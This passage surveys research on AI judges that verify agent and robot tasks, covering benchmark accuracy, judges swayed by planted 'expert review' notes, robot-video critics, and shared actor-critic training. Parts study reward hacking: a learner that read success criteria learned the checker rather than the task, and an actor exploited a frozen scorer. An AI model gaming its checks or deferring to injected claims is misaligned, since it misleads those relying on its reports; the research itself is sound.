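To test the Universal Verifier, the researchers built CUAVerifierBench, a set of runs from the small web agent Fara-7B with human labels for both process and outcome. Microsoft's own experts labelled the 140 runs in one part, and annotators working for Browserbase labelled the 106 runs in the other. The researchers also tested two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their original models and with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses.

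| Judge | Microsoft: failures passed | Microsoft: successes rejected | Browserbase: failures passed | Browserbase: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The design explains only part of the Universal Verifier's advantage, although Rosset and colleagues credit the design and not the model. They also ran the Universal Verifier with GPT-4o on the Microsoft runs, where it passed 36% of the failures and rejected 12% of the successes. Comparing these results with WebVoyager's shows roughly how much each change contributes. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut the false-positive rate by about 35 points with either design, while switching from WebVoyager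 to the Universal Verifier cut it by about 9 points with either model.

The near-zero rate on those runs therefore comes mostly from the newer model. The design mainly makes the judge less likely to reject good work, by 12 points with either model. On the Browserbase runs, the design had a larger effect on false approvals, cutting them from 28% to 8% with GPT-5.2, but it also rejected more successful runs than WebVoyager did.

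The 1% figure is probably optimistic as well, because the verifier's designer repeatedly checked new versions against the Microsoft runs. The Browserbase runs are a better test, but their labels have a different problem.

Rosset and colleagues say that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. They measure this with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the Browserbase outcomes, κ was 0.58 for the verifier and the human labels, and 0.53 to 0.57 for pairs of annotators. But the annotators had already seen the verifier's verdict and reasoning when they gave those labels.

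The annotators' earlier, blind labels agreed with the verifier much less, with a κ of 0.39. Measured against those labels, the verifier still passed only 5% of the failures, but it rejected 62% of the successes. After seeing the verifier's output, the annotators changed 34 individual outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure.

Some of these changes were real corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche meeting several conditions because the agent had set the right filters, even though a cheaper car was visible in the results. Other changes may have been deference to a detailed and confident explanation. The study can't separate the two, so the blind labels are the fairer test of whether the verifier agrees with people.

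People also disagree about what success means. When an expert on the team rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counted as successful, 8 were failures under the Universal Verifier's guidelines. In one, the task was to open an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. Subramanian's test used the same benchmark, so some of the successes that strict judges rejected there may have been doubtful.

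### Judges that gather their own evidence

Choosing screenshots well doesn't help if none of them shows whether the task succeeded. An agent may have changed a file or a background setting that never appeared on the screen. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a judge called VAGEN that can look for such evidence on the computer itself.

VAGEN begins with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes that would mislead the judge. If this evidence is insufficient, VAGEN looks at earlier screenshots, and if those are also insufficient, it can run commands or use the mouse and keyboard. For example, if the agent was supposed to buy a book, VAGEN can open the shop's order page.

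In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the actor and also judged its own work in a fresh context. It completed 55.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and its verdicts matched the checking scripts 83.1% of the time. Approving every attempt would have matched the scripts 55.9% of the time, so it is misleading to compare the two figures as evidence that tasks are easier to verify than to solve, as Cui and colleagues do. The figures in *SELU* have the same problem.

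A more informative comparison is between VAGEN and six judges that only read the recorded run. All seven used the same Claude model. People relabeled a number of successful runs that the scripts had rejected. Against the corrected labels, VAGEN was right 92.9% of the time, and the other six were right between 73.8% and 84.7%. The reported figures imply that VAGEN passed about 11% of Claude's failed runs and that the most accurate of the six passed about 24%. The same model can therefore judge its own work much better when it has better evidence.

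VAGEN was most accurate with both kinds of evidence. Its accuracy, measured against the scripts, fell from 83.1% to 78.5% without the tools for acting on the computer, and to 80.5% without the tool for viewing earlier screenshots. With all of these tools, it averaged 17.4 steps per run, compared with 6.4 when it could only inspect the recording.

Better verdicts also worked better as a training reward. Training with VAGEN raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5, a weaker agent, from 22.4% to 34.3% on the benchmark, compared with 30.5% when the reward came from an earlier judge that also explored the environment. As with JEV, the critic and the model it trained had different weights.

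The benefit extends beyond desktop work. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks involving databases, files and web research, also found that tools and access to the environment substantially improve a judge's accuracy.

Some questions require a judge to create the evidence. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) places the judge in a simulated world as another character. To find out how an agent responds to a request, the judge can walk up to it and ask for a coffee. The judge decides in advance what would count as a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence.

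A judge that acts can also damage the evidence, for example by changing the setting it was supposed to check. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that evaluates computer-use agents without ever changing the environment. If it has only a recording, and the recording contains no evidence about a requirement, it gives no verdict. It makes tens of tool and model calls per run, about ten times as many as a simple judge, so it is better suited to filtering training data than to checking an agent while a user waits.

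### When the judge already has someone else's verdict

Access to evidence doesn't ensure that a judge will rely on it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed a run three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the process with an added note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident that it met all the requirements, or that it did not, whichever contradicted the judge's original verdict.

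The roughly 980 runs came from five datasets, three from *AJ-Bench* and two of coding and terminal tasks. The last column below shows the judge's accuracy if it receives a note only on the runs it would otherwise have judged correctly.

| Judge | Accuracy without notes | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% |
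| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the notes and the least accurate with them. Even a hesitant remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run overturned 8% of the four judges' correct verdicts.

In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run. With the note, it made the same checks and acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it failed the run, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

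This pattern, which Brown and colleagues call over-trust, accounted for about 75% of the harmful changes by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. In the remaining cases, the judges invented a reason to agree with the note or stopped investigating too early. Other language models classified the changes, but three people who independently reviewed 97 of them also found over-trust in most.

The Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often on runs where they took more steps to investigate, although those runs may simply have been harder.

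On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. A judge with agreement bias can therefore still be swayed toward a verdict of failure.

Sonnet had also produced the coding and terminal runs, so on those it was judging its own work. In the pooled counts, the notes overturned 5% of its correct verdicts on its own runs and 21% on the others, and corrected 6% of its wrong verdicts on its own runs and 71% on the others. Brown and colleagues suggest self-preference as a possible reason why the notes overturned so few correct verdicts on Sonnet's own runs. The low rate of corrections suggests that Sonnet was less likely to change any verdict on its own runs, right or wrong. Differences between the datasets could explain part of this, since Qwen's correction rate was also lower on the same runs, at 28% compared with 64% on the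 others.

The researchers tried four remedies on Sonnet. In this table, a harmful change turns a right verdict into a wrong one, and a helpful change does the opposite.

| Remedy | Harmful changes | Helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warn the judge that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Make it cite evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Add instructions distilled from its past runs | 8% | 13% |
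| Have a second pass check each "fail" for evidence | 16% | 29% |

Brown and colleagues emphasise that the most effective remedies also removed many helpful changes. The one-line warning still seems worthwhile if the notes are no more reliable than in this experiment. Suppose a judge gets 75 of 100 runs right and receives a contradictory note on every one. It would lose about 14 correct verdicts and gain about 8 without the warning, but lose about 4 and gain 3 with it. If the notes came from careful reviewers who were usually right, ignoring them could do more harm than good.

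Developers can also change how they pass on an earlier review. In another test, Sonnet read a note naming every error type on a list, then marked which types appeared in failed runs. When the note was worded as a claim that the errors were there, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the note was worded as a request to verify them, Sonnet marked 22% to 24%. Bug-finding prompts are closer to the second kind of note, since they don't claim that any particular problem exists.

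## How accurately models judge embodied tasks

A judge of web or desktop work can often check what happened by reading a page or opening a file, but a judge of a physical robot usually has only video from a few cameras. ALFWorld's simulator records whether a mug is hot, but in footage of a real kitchen a heated mug can look the same as a cold one.

### What video leaves out

Many robot failures are small. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes pegs that stop just short of full insertion, grippers that appear closed but never touch the object, and parts released slightly too early. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gripper one millimetre out of place can make an attempt fail.

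Sometimes the cameras don't show whether a task has succeeded. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid et al., 2025), a simulated two-armed robot pushed a peg into a socket. None of the four camera views showed whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers took that information from the simulator and used it to add a bonus to the reward. With a real robot, they would have needed another camera or a sensor.

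The last frame also may not show how the scene came about. If the instruction is to press a button twice, the final image may look the same after one press. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested a judge trained on robot video on attempts from laboratories outside its robot training data. Its AUROC was 0.890 with ten frames from the whole attempt plus final images from any other cameras, but 0.776 with the final frame alone. The critic in *SELU* has the same limitation because it sees only the last image.

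A person often has to supply the ground truth for robot videos by watching them, because the videos have no test suite. One annotator labelled 200 public clips for Chen and found 65 too ambiguous to call. Chen excluded these when calculating accuracy, so the scores on the other 135 clips are weak evidence of how a judge would do on ordinary footage.

### Familiar and unfamiliar robots

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged or constructed most of the rest. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes a judge passes and the share of failures it catches, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 77%, followed by the open model Gemma-4-31B at 75%. GPT-4o scored 69%. GPT-5's results on Andrade and colleagues' web and desktop runs work out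 to 82% by the same measure, but the two studies used different models, and their failures may not be equally hard to spot.

Accuracy depended more on the kind of evidence than on the robot or the task. The judges were nearly perfect when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but close to chance when it depended on whether two things had touched. On contact-heavy assembly tasks, no model exceeded 60%.

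When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to answer "success", much like the judges of web runs. More reasoning didn't remove this bias, and wrong verdicts tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome raised the best judge's score by only about two points.

Five of the models had been trained specifically to detect robot failures, and all five did worse than the general models they started from. One of them, RoboReward-8B, scored only 62%, although it had the lowest average error, ahead of GPT-5, on its developers' own benchmark in *RoboReward* (2026). A model can evidently learn the failures in one collection of recordings without getting better at recognising failures in general.

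RoboJev shows the same pattern in a much newer model. Chen trained JEV-27B-VL, a version of JEV that reads images, on 52,598 robot attempts. The table gives the model's balanced accuracy before and after training. The SO-101 is a low-cost robot arm, and the training data included other recordings from the same setup.

| Test recordings | Before robot training | After robot training |
|---|---|---|
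| SO-101, all 268 attempts | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| SO-101, the 80 attempts at two new tasks | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Unfamiliar laboratories, 459 attempts | 79.4% | 78.2% |

Training helped the judge on the familiar robot but had no measurable effect on unfamiliar ones. The judge's probabilities were also less reliable on unfamiliar robots, where its expected calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.03 on the familiar robot.

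GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the full set of SO-101 attempts and 96.3% on the two new tasks, with only four frames per attempt. On the clear public clips, RoboJev, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were each right between 92% and 95% of the time. RoboJev isn't an independent check on Astra, because Astra supplied some of RoboJev's training labels. Chen also looked at the test sets during development, so RoboJev's scores may be slightly too high.

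Judges of robot video can be too strict, like some judges of web runs. *OSCAR* (2026) compares GPT-5's verdicts with human labels on 100 real-robot clips. GPT-5 caught 45 of the 50 failures but passed only 33 of the 50 successes, so its verdicts would have given a success rate of 38% instead of 50%.

Models built for robotics also make basic mistakes. *RoboReward* shows Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scoring two attempts to pull out a drawer. The model gave 5 out of 5 to the attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to the one that opened it. These errors are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the model is wrong.

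### Training a critic on a robot's failures

Sudhakar and colleagues trained a critic for a narrower job, which is to look at two images and say which one shows more progress on the task. They built the training pairs from recorded attempts in two ways:

- Both images come from one successful attempt, between 4 and 16 time steps apart. The later image counts as better.
- One image comes from a successful attempt and the other from a failed attempt that began in the same position. Both show the same moment, and the image from the success counts as better.

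The second kind of pair teaches the critic how this particular robot tends to fail. Both attempts start from the same position because otherwise the critic could treat a difference in where the objects lay as a sign of failure. A person only has to label each attempt as a success or a failure. Some of the labels must be arbitrary, though, because the first frames of the two attempts look nearly identical.

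On eight simulated kitchen tasks, the critics chose the right image this often:

| Critic | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, no fine-tuning | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3, no fine-tuning | 54.7% |
| ROVER, a method that prompts a model to track subtasks | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on successes only | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on successes and failures | 93.6% |

Guessing would score 50%, because the task is to choose the better of two images. The untuned Qwen model is larger than the tuned ones, so model size can't explain why the tuned models did better. On recordings of real robots, the full method reached 90.0%, compared with 55.4% for Gemini 3. These figures aren't comparable with the 77% in *FailBench*, where the task is to decide whether an attempt succeeded.

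The researchers then used the critic to choose a robot's actions. At each decision, the actor, a separate model, proposes 100 short sequences of movements, and the system keeps five that differ clearly. A video model predicts an image of where each of these would lead. The critic compares the images in pairs, and the robot carries out the sequence whose image wins the most comparisons.

On real robots, this raised successes from 23 to 32 out of 50 when stacking a cup on a block, from 11 to 16 when picking up a Lego brick, and from 6 to 8 when placing the brick in a bowl. The average gain was 11 percentage points. None of the three differences rules out chance by itself, but together they are reasonable evidence that the critic helps.

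In simulation, average success over 18 tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. Success rose on 12 tasks and fell on five. For example, success at moving an object from the sink to the counter fell from 89% to 76%. The simulator rendered the future images in these tests, so the losses must have come from the critic preferring worse actions, not from poor video predictions.

A critic trained only on successes barely helped the real robot, which picked up the brick 12 times and placed it 6 times, compared with 11 and 6 for the actor alone. In the kitchen simulation, a critic trained the same way averaged 88.6% accuracy, close to the full method's 93.6%, but it was much less accurate on pairs of a success and a failure, the comparisons that matter most when choosing an action.

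Even a perfect critic can only choose among the actions it is offered. In an idealised test, always picking the best one raised success from 31% to 48%. The method is also slow, because predicting five videos for each decision takes about 25 seconds on eight GPUs.

### Answering the question before judging

*PhyCritic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to work out its own answer before it compares two other answers. The questions are about physical scenes. In one example, the judge sees a video of someone cooking vegetables and has to decide what they should do next. One answer is to press the oven's start button, and the other is to push the tray further in. The judge first concludes that the tray is in place and the door is closed, so the next step is to start the oven. It then prefers the first answer because that answer matches its own.

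Training had two stages, both using GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the first, the model learned to answer physical questions. In the second, it answered a question and then chose between two answers from other models, one right and one wrong. The reward was weighted 0.7 for choosing correctly, 0.2 for answering correctly itself, and 0.1 for following the required format.

On the researchers' benchmark of 225 such comparisons, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 68.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger general model, scored 78.2%. Removing the step in which the judge answers for itself lowered the trained model's score to 64.4%. Keeping the step but not rewarding correct answers lowered it to 65.8%.

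The drop from 68.0% to 64.4% is a difference of eight questions, which could easily be chance, although scores on two other benchmarks also fell slightly. Removing the list of evaluation criteria from the prompt lowered the score about as much, to 63.9%. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore comes from the rest of the training.

In this design, the judge writes its own answer with both candidate answers already in the prompt, so they can influence it. Having the judge answer first in a separate call, as in self-grounded verification, would avoid this. A judge that relies on its own answer will also tend to reject a correct answer when its own is wrong. Xiong and colleagues found a strong correlation between judging correctly and answering correctly, as expected if the judge uses its own answer as a reference.

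*PhyCritic*'s benchmark tests judgments of written answers, so it doesn't show that answering first would help a judge decide whether a robot completed a task. Training raised the model's own score on a separate benchmark of physical questions from 54.3% to 63.9%, but the first stage alone had already brought it to 61.8%.

### When the learner can read the success criteria

Simulated tasks don't have to be judged from video, because a script can check the position of every object. But the script may require something that isn't in the instruction. For example, RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot, has a button-pressing task whose script requires the robot to press the blue button exactly twice, between two groups of red presses, though the instruction doesn't include this requirement.

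Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied what an agent learns if it can read such a script in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* The actor, GPT-6 Astra, controlled the robot by writing code, and its weights stayed fixed. After each batch of attempts, a second agent called the learner, Claude Opus 5.5, revised a library of reusable code and notes for Astra. The learner always saw the recorded attempts and whether each one had succeeded. In one of the experiment's two versions, it could also read the success criteria and the detailed scores. Astra never saw the criteria.

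The learner had five rounds of practice on each of 25 tasks. The researchers had already sorted the tasks by whether the criteria matched the instruction. For the 16 tasks where they didn't match, they also wrote new criteria that checked only what the instruction asked for, and judged the same attempts again. The success rates on new layouts were:

| Tasks and criteria | No library | Learner saw only success or failure | Learner also read the original criteria |
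|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks with matching criteria | 53.3% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 16 other tasks, original criteria | 8.4% | 27.8% | 51.6% |
| Same 16 tasks, rewritten criteria | – | 47.2% | 45.0% |

Reading the criteria helped only where they differed from the instruction, and the advantage disappeared under the rewritten criteria. In the button task, the library from the learner that had read the script succeeded on all 20 layouts under the original criteria and on none under the rewritten ones. Across the tasks, this learner's libraries did about as well as the others under the rewritten criteria, so it had still learned a good deal about the tasks, but its extra 24 points under the original criteria came from learning the checker's criteria.

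Huang and colleagues also let the learner read the rewritten criteria for ten of the tasks. The resulting libraries succeeded 65.0% of the time under those criteria but 13.5% under the original ones. In a pouring task, the robot no longer set the bottle upright afterwards, because only the original criteria required it.

The benefit of reading the criteria didn't carry over to new tasks either. On ten RoboDojo tasks that the learner hadn't practised, Astra succeeded 65 times out of 200 without a library, 80 times with a library based on success alone, and 71 times with a library based on the criteria. The difference between 80 and 71 is too small to show that reading the criteria does harm.

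The results also raise doubts about the original script as ground truth. By the rewritten criteria, 151 of the 320 attempts with the success-only libraries followed the instruction, but the original script had marked 64 of those as failures. The researchers wrote the new criteria themselves, but they checked every changed verdict by hand and found no mistakes in the new verdicts. They haven't repeated this on another benchmark. A learner working with a real robot would get less reliable feedback than the simulator gave here, particularly if a vision-language model supplied the verdicts.

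### Robot models that both act and score

In the systems above, one model acts and another judges. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLAC, a model that can do both. Depending on the prompt, it outputs a movement of the robot arm, a score for how much closer one image is to the goal than another, or a 1 or 0 for whether the task is complete.

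The labels for scoring come mostly from elapsed time. In a video of a successful attempt, each frame's progress label is proportional to the time that has passed. For the completion question, frames from the first 80% of the video count as unfinished and those from the last 5% as finished. The training data also includes some videos paired with the wrong instruction, which the model learns to score as no progress.

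VLAC can act and judge with the same weights, but its reinforcement learning on real robots used two separate models. A version with 2 billion parameters acted and learned from the rewards supplied by a version with 8 billion, which also decided when the task was done. Across four tasks, including unfolding a mat and scooping rice, the smaller model's success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, though each final figure comes from only ten trials. The result supports using a larger critic from the same family, but it doesn't show that a model can judge itself.

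Zhai and colleagues checked whether VLAC's scores rose in the same order as the frames of a video. When VLAC had one example of the task to refer to, the match was 0.89 for successful attempts and 0.44 for failed ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores therefore respond to failure, but this measure doesn't give a false-positive rate for the completion signal, which a developer would need to know before trusting the signal to end an attempt.

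Learning to score progress seems to have helped VLAC perform tasks. After training on demonstrations of five tasks, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 16% for a version without the progress training. That version sometimes went on to put down an object it had never picked up.

Ghasemipour and colleagues, in a project completed at Google DeepMind in 2024, used one starting model for both roles and then separated them. They first trained PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to imitate demonstrations and to predict how many steps remained until the goal. The reward for an action was the change in that prediction:

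reward = predicted steps remaining before the action − predicted steps remaining after it

If the prediction falls from 40 to 37, the reward is 3. If the robot drops the peg and the prediction jumps from 10 to 60, the reward is −50. The system counts the task as complete when the prediction falls below a small threshold.

The researchers made two copies of the model for reinforcement learning. One became the actor and kept training, except for the part that processes images. The other stayed frozen, supplied the rewards and judged success. The copies didn't always come from the same point in the first stage of training, because the two abilities peaked at different times and a single set of weights would have forced a compromise. In the peg task, the model imitated the demonstrations best, by the usual measure of prediction error, after 5,000 to 10,000 training steps, but it needed 100,000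 or more before it could act well.

When real robots pushed blocks around a table, the actor's success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%. One person reset several robots but didn't judge whether they had succeeded. The improvement is indirect evidence that the frozen copy's scores were useful, but it doesn't show how often its success verdicts were right. The researchers say that the threshold on steps remaining was much more reliable than training the model to answer a yes-or-no question about success, but they give no figures for either.

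Freezing the scorer keeps it from becoming more lenient as the actor trains, but the actor can still learn to exploit its mistakes. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates could fall if training continued after they peaked, and they suspect that the actor was optimising the predicted reward at the expense of the task.

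## What happens when one model is fine-tuned on both roles at once

The robot models of Zhai and colleagues and Ghasemipour and colleagues learned to act and to score in the same training run, but both projects used separate models for the two roles during reinforcement learning. Keeping both roles in one set of weights carries a risk well known from older actor-critic programs, many of which process the observation with a shared network that has one output for actions and another for predicted rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that sharing saves computation and can help the network learn useful features, but the actor and the critic need somewhat different ones. If the critic's errors dominate training, the shared part may become good at predicting rewards but poor at improving actions. If the actor's errors dominate, the critic may become inaccurate and make training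 unstable.

A language model that plays both roles shares even more between them, because only the prompt determines which role it takes. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a method in which a single model can choose an action, predict what would follow, evaluate the action and revise it. To measure how much this sharing hurts performance, an experimenter has to compare one model trained for both roles with two models trained for one role each.

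Li and colleagues made this comparison for an embodied agent in their SELU paper, first released in October 2024. They used LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL, which have about 7 billion parameters each and are far weaker than current models. The 2025 journal version reports the same main gains, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models.

### How SELU makes its training data

The agent works in two simulated homes. In AI2-THOR it picks up, opens and breaks objects, and in VirtualHome it grabs objects, opens them and sits down. The actor sees the room from the agent's own viewpoint and chooses from a list of actions. The critic sees the room from a camera that also shows the agent. The simulator never tells either of them whether an attempt succeeded, so all the training data depends on the critic's answers:

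1. The actor attempts an instruction, such as "break the mug".
2. The critic looks at the last image and says whether the mug is broken. If it says yes, the system keeps the attempt. Each step becomes a training example for the actor, and the last image becomes one for the critic, with the label "yes".
3. If the critic says no, it gets two more questions. It first describes the state of the mug, then decides whether an object in that state means that the agent has completed the instruction. If the answer is now yes, the system keeps the attempt as before.
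4. If the answer is still no, the critic looks for anything else that the agent broke. If it finds a broken bowl, say, the system changes the instruction to "break the bowl" and keeps the attempt as a success at that task. This is called hindsight relabelling.
5. The researchers fine-tune the actor on the action examples and the critic on the judged images.

Relabelling lets the models learn from failed attempts and keeps difficult instructions in the data. When Li and colleagues left it out, the critic's accuracy on AI2-THOR's opening tasks was 31.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full method. Across all the AI2-THOR tasks, the critic's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.2% and the actor's success rate from 69.6% to 57.1%.

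The extra questions also helped. When the researchers removed both the questions and the relabelling, and trained the actor on whatever the untrained critic had approved, the actor completed 48.8% of the tasks, compared with 49.6% before any training.

However, the procedure rechecks only the "no" answers, so a mistaken "yes" goes straight into the training data for both roles. The critic also never trains on an image labelled as a failure. Relabelling can introduce new mistakes, because a final image of an open cupboard doesn't show whether the agent opened it or found it that way.

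### One model compared with two

SELU normally uses two copies of the starting model and trains one for each role. In a variant called SELU-One, the researchers trained a single model on the two datasets combined. These are the results for LLaVA:

| | AI2-THOR: correct verdicts | AI2-THOR: tasks completed | VirtualHome: correct verdicts | VirtualHome: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9% | 49.6% | 44.2% | 68.3% |
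| One model trained for both roles | 41.6% | 68.1% | 36.5% | 92.3% |
| Two models, one for each role | 83.1% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 94.8% |

The shared model acted nearly as well as the separate actor, scoring about 1.5 points lower in one home and 2.5 in the other. As a judge, it trailed the separate critic by about 40 points and did worse than the model had before any training.

The shared model's loss of judging accuracy varied between tasks. On AI2-THOR's breaking tasks, accuracy fell from 50.5% before training to 25.5% in the shared model, while the separate critic reached 87.5%. On the opening tasks, the shared model scored 30.5%, almost the same as the 31.5% from a separate critic trained without relabelling. Poor training data can therefore make a model with only one role judge about as badly. The shared model judged better than the untrained one on only one task, sitting down in VirtualHome,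 and only slightly.

Li and colleagues also tried SELU with Qwen-VL. Training separate actor and critic models raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 62.6% to 86.9% and the success rate from 38.9% to 61.6%. Those results don't include a shared model, so the evidence that training one model on both roles does damage comes only from LLaVA.

### What the accuracy scores leave open

The results tables give the critic's overall accuracy on each task, but not the share of attempts that succeeded or separate results for successful and failed attempts. This makes it hard to tell what went wrong with the shared model.

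The shared model scored 25.5% on breaking objects in AI2-THOR and 15.7% on opening them in VirtualHome. If half of the test attempts were successes, a critic that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Either the tests were far from balanced, or the model did worse than a critic that ignored the images.

On the opening tasks, the shared and separate critics' scores add up to 98% in AI2-THOR and 99% in VirtualHome, close to the 100% they would total if one critic approved every attempt and the other rejected every attempt. In VirtualHome, the separate critic's score of 83.3% also equals the untrained actor's success rate. A critic trained only on "yes" labels could get that score by approving everything the untrained actor did.

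This may be a coincidence, and it doesn't explain the results on every task. But it means the separate critic's high accuracy on opening tasks isn't good evidence that it could recognise a failure. Its false-positive and false-negative rates would show whether it could. It would also help to know whether all the critics judged the same attempts, because a better actor produces a different mix of successes and failures.

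### Possible causes of the damage

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They tried different rates for the actor and the critic on AI2-THOR's picking-up tasks and settled on 2 × 10⁻⁵ for acting and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for judging. They argue that because the two datasets differ in size, any single rate makes the model learn too little from one or fit the other too closely.

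A learning rate that suits the actor would be about ten times too high for the critic, which may well partly explain why a shared model acts well but judges badly. But the test of learning rates shows only that the two roles have different best rates when a model learns each one alone. In a shared model, a developer can partly adjust for this difference by giving the judging examples less weight in the training objective or changing how often they appear. The comparison would be more convincing if the shared model still judged badly after such adjustments.

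The verdicts became less accurate after the combined training, so something in that training must have made them worse. Learning too little from the judging data can't be the whole explanation either, because it would have left their accuracy about the same.

One possible cause is that the actor gets many more training examples than the critic. An attempt with ten actions gives the actor ten examples and the critic one. The researchers also made several prompts from each image by shuffling the list of available actions, which added more action examples. If they made three versions of each prompt, the actor would have 30 examples for each one the critic had. Most updates would then improve the model's choice of actions, and few would help preserve its ability to judge.

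These updates may have changed the form of the model's answers. The actor's answers name an action and an object, while the critic's begin with yes or no. After so much practice with actions, a shared model might sometimes name an action when asked whether an attempt succeeded. A scoring program would probably mark that answer wrong either way, which could push accuracy below 50% even on a balanced test. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether this happened.

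The "yes" labels may also have contributed to the shared model's lower score as a critic. A model can fit them perfectly by approving everything, and a high learning rate could make it learn to do that quickly. The labels alone can't explain the lower score, because the separate critic was trained on the same kind of labels and scored much higher. But they might do more harm when combined with the actor's higher learning rate.

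Limited capacity could also matter. The researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Separate models each have their own set, but the shared model has to fit both roles into one. A larger set or a larger base model might have room for both.

These explanations don't make damage inevitable. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) reports that training a model to judge improved it as both actor and critic, though the method didn't mix action examples with one-sided labels.

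### How a damaged critic affects the next round

The shared model's good success rate can be misleading, because the damage to its judgment comes too late to affect the first round of training. Both versions of SELU use the same untrained critic to help produce the actor's first dataset. Li and colleagues point out that the shared model, having since become a worse judge, would misjudge the attempts collected in later rounds.

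A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each critic is as accurate on failures as on successes, and apply the overall AI2-THOR figures to 1,000 new attempts by each version's actor:

| | Shared model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 681 | 696 |
| Successes approved | 283 | 578 |
| Failures approved | 186 | 51 |
| Precision | 60% | 92% |
| Verifier gain | −8 points | +22 points |

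Filtering with the shared critic would leave worse training data than not filtering, because the approved attempts would contain a smaller share of successes than the full set. The real figures could be better or worse, depending on which mistakes the critic makes. SELU would then ask about the rejected attempts again and relabel some of them, but the same damaged model would answer those questions.

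The errors could also reinforce themselves. If the critic wrongly approves an image of an unbroken mug, that image enters its next dataset as an example of a broken mug, and the actor learns to repeat the actions that led there. Mistaken approvals have the same effect with two models, but a more accurate critic should make fewer of them.

Even with two models, SELU gained little after its first round of training. When the researchers repeated the training on picking-up tasks, the actor and critic both improved greatly at first and then fluctuated. They suspect that the critic was holding back further progress, because one final image can't show which of two successful attempts was better. They tried giving the critic more images, but the small model couldn't make good use of them.

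### A planner and a reflector in one model

Sharing weights between roles hurt a different agent, RetroAct, much less. In *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization*, Feng, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models as the agent's planner, which chooses actions, and its reflector, which reads the record of a failed attempt and writes advice for the next one.

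The researchers trained RetroAct in two stages. A larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, first performed both roles, and rules selected its good examples for the smaller models to imitate. The planner and the reflector then learned from trial and error. The environment's score was the planner's reward, and the reflector's reward was the change in score after its advice:

reward for advice = score on the next attempt − score on the failed attempt

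If a database query scores 0.4 and the next attempt scores 0.9, the advice gets a reward of 0.5. Advice that makes the next attempt worse gets a negative reward.

The researchers kept imitation examples in the second stage so that the models wouldn't forget what they learned in the first. In one test, this raised the average score from 64.2 to 66.2, but doubling the weight of these examples lowered it to 62.7.

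The main version used two separate models. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama, it produced these scores over ten attempts per task:

| | First attempt | Final attempt | Effect of using one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, answering questions with a search tool | 60.9 | 71.5 | Almost no loss |
| ALFWorld, household chores in text | 82.8 | 97.0 | About 10% lower |
| InterCode, writing database queries | 41.1 | 54.2 | About 10% lower |

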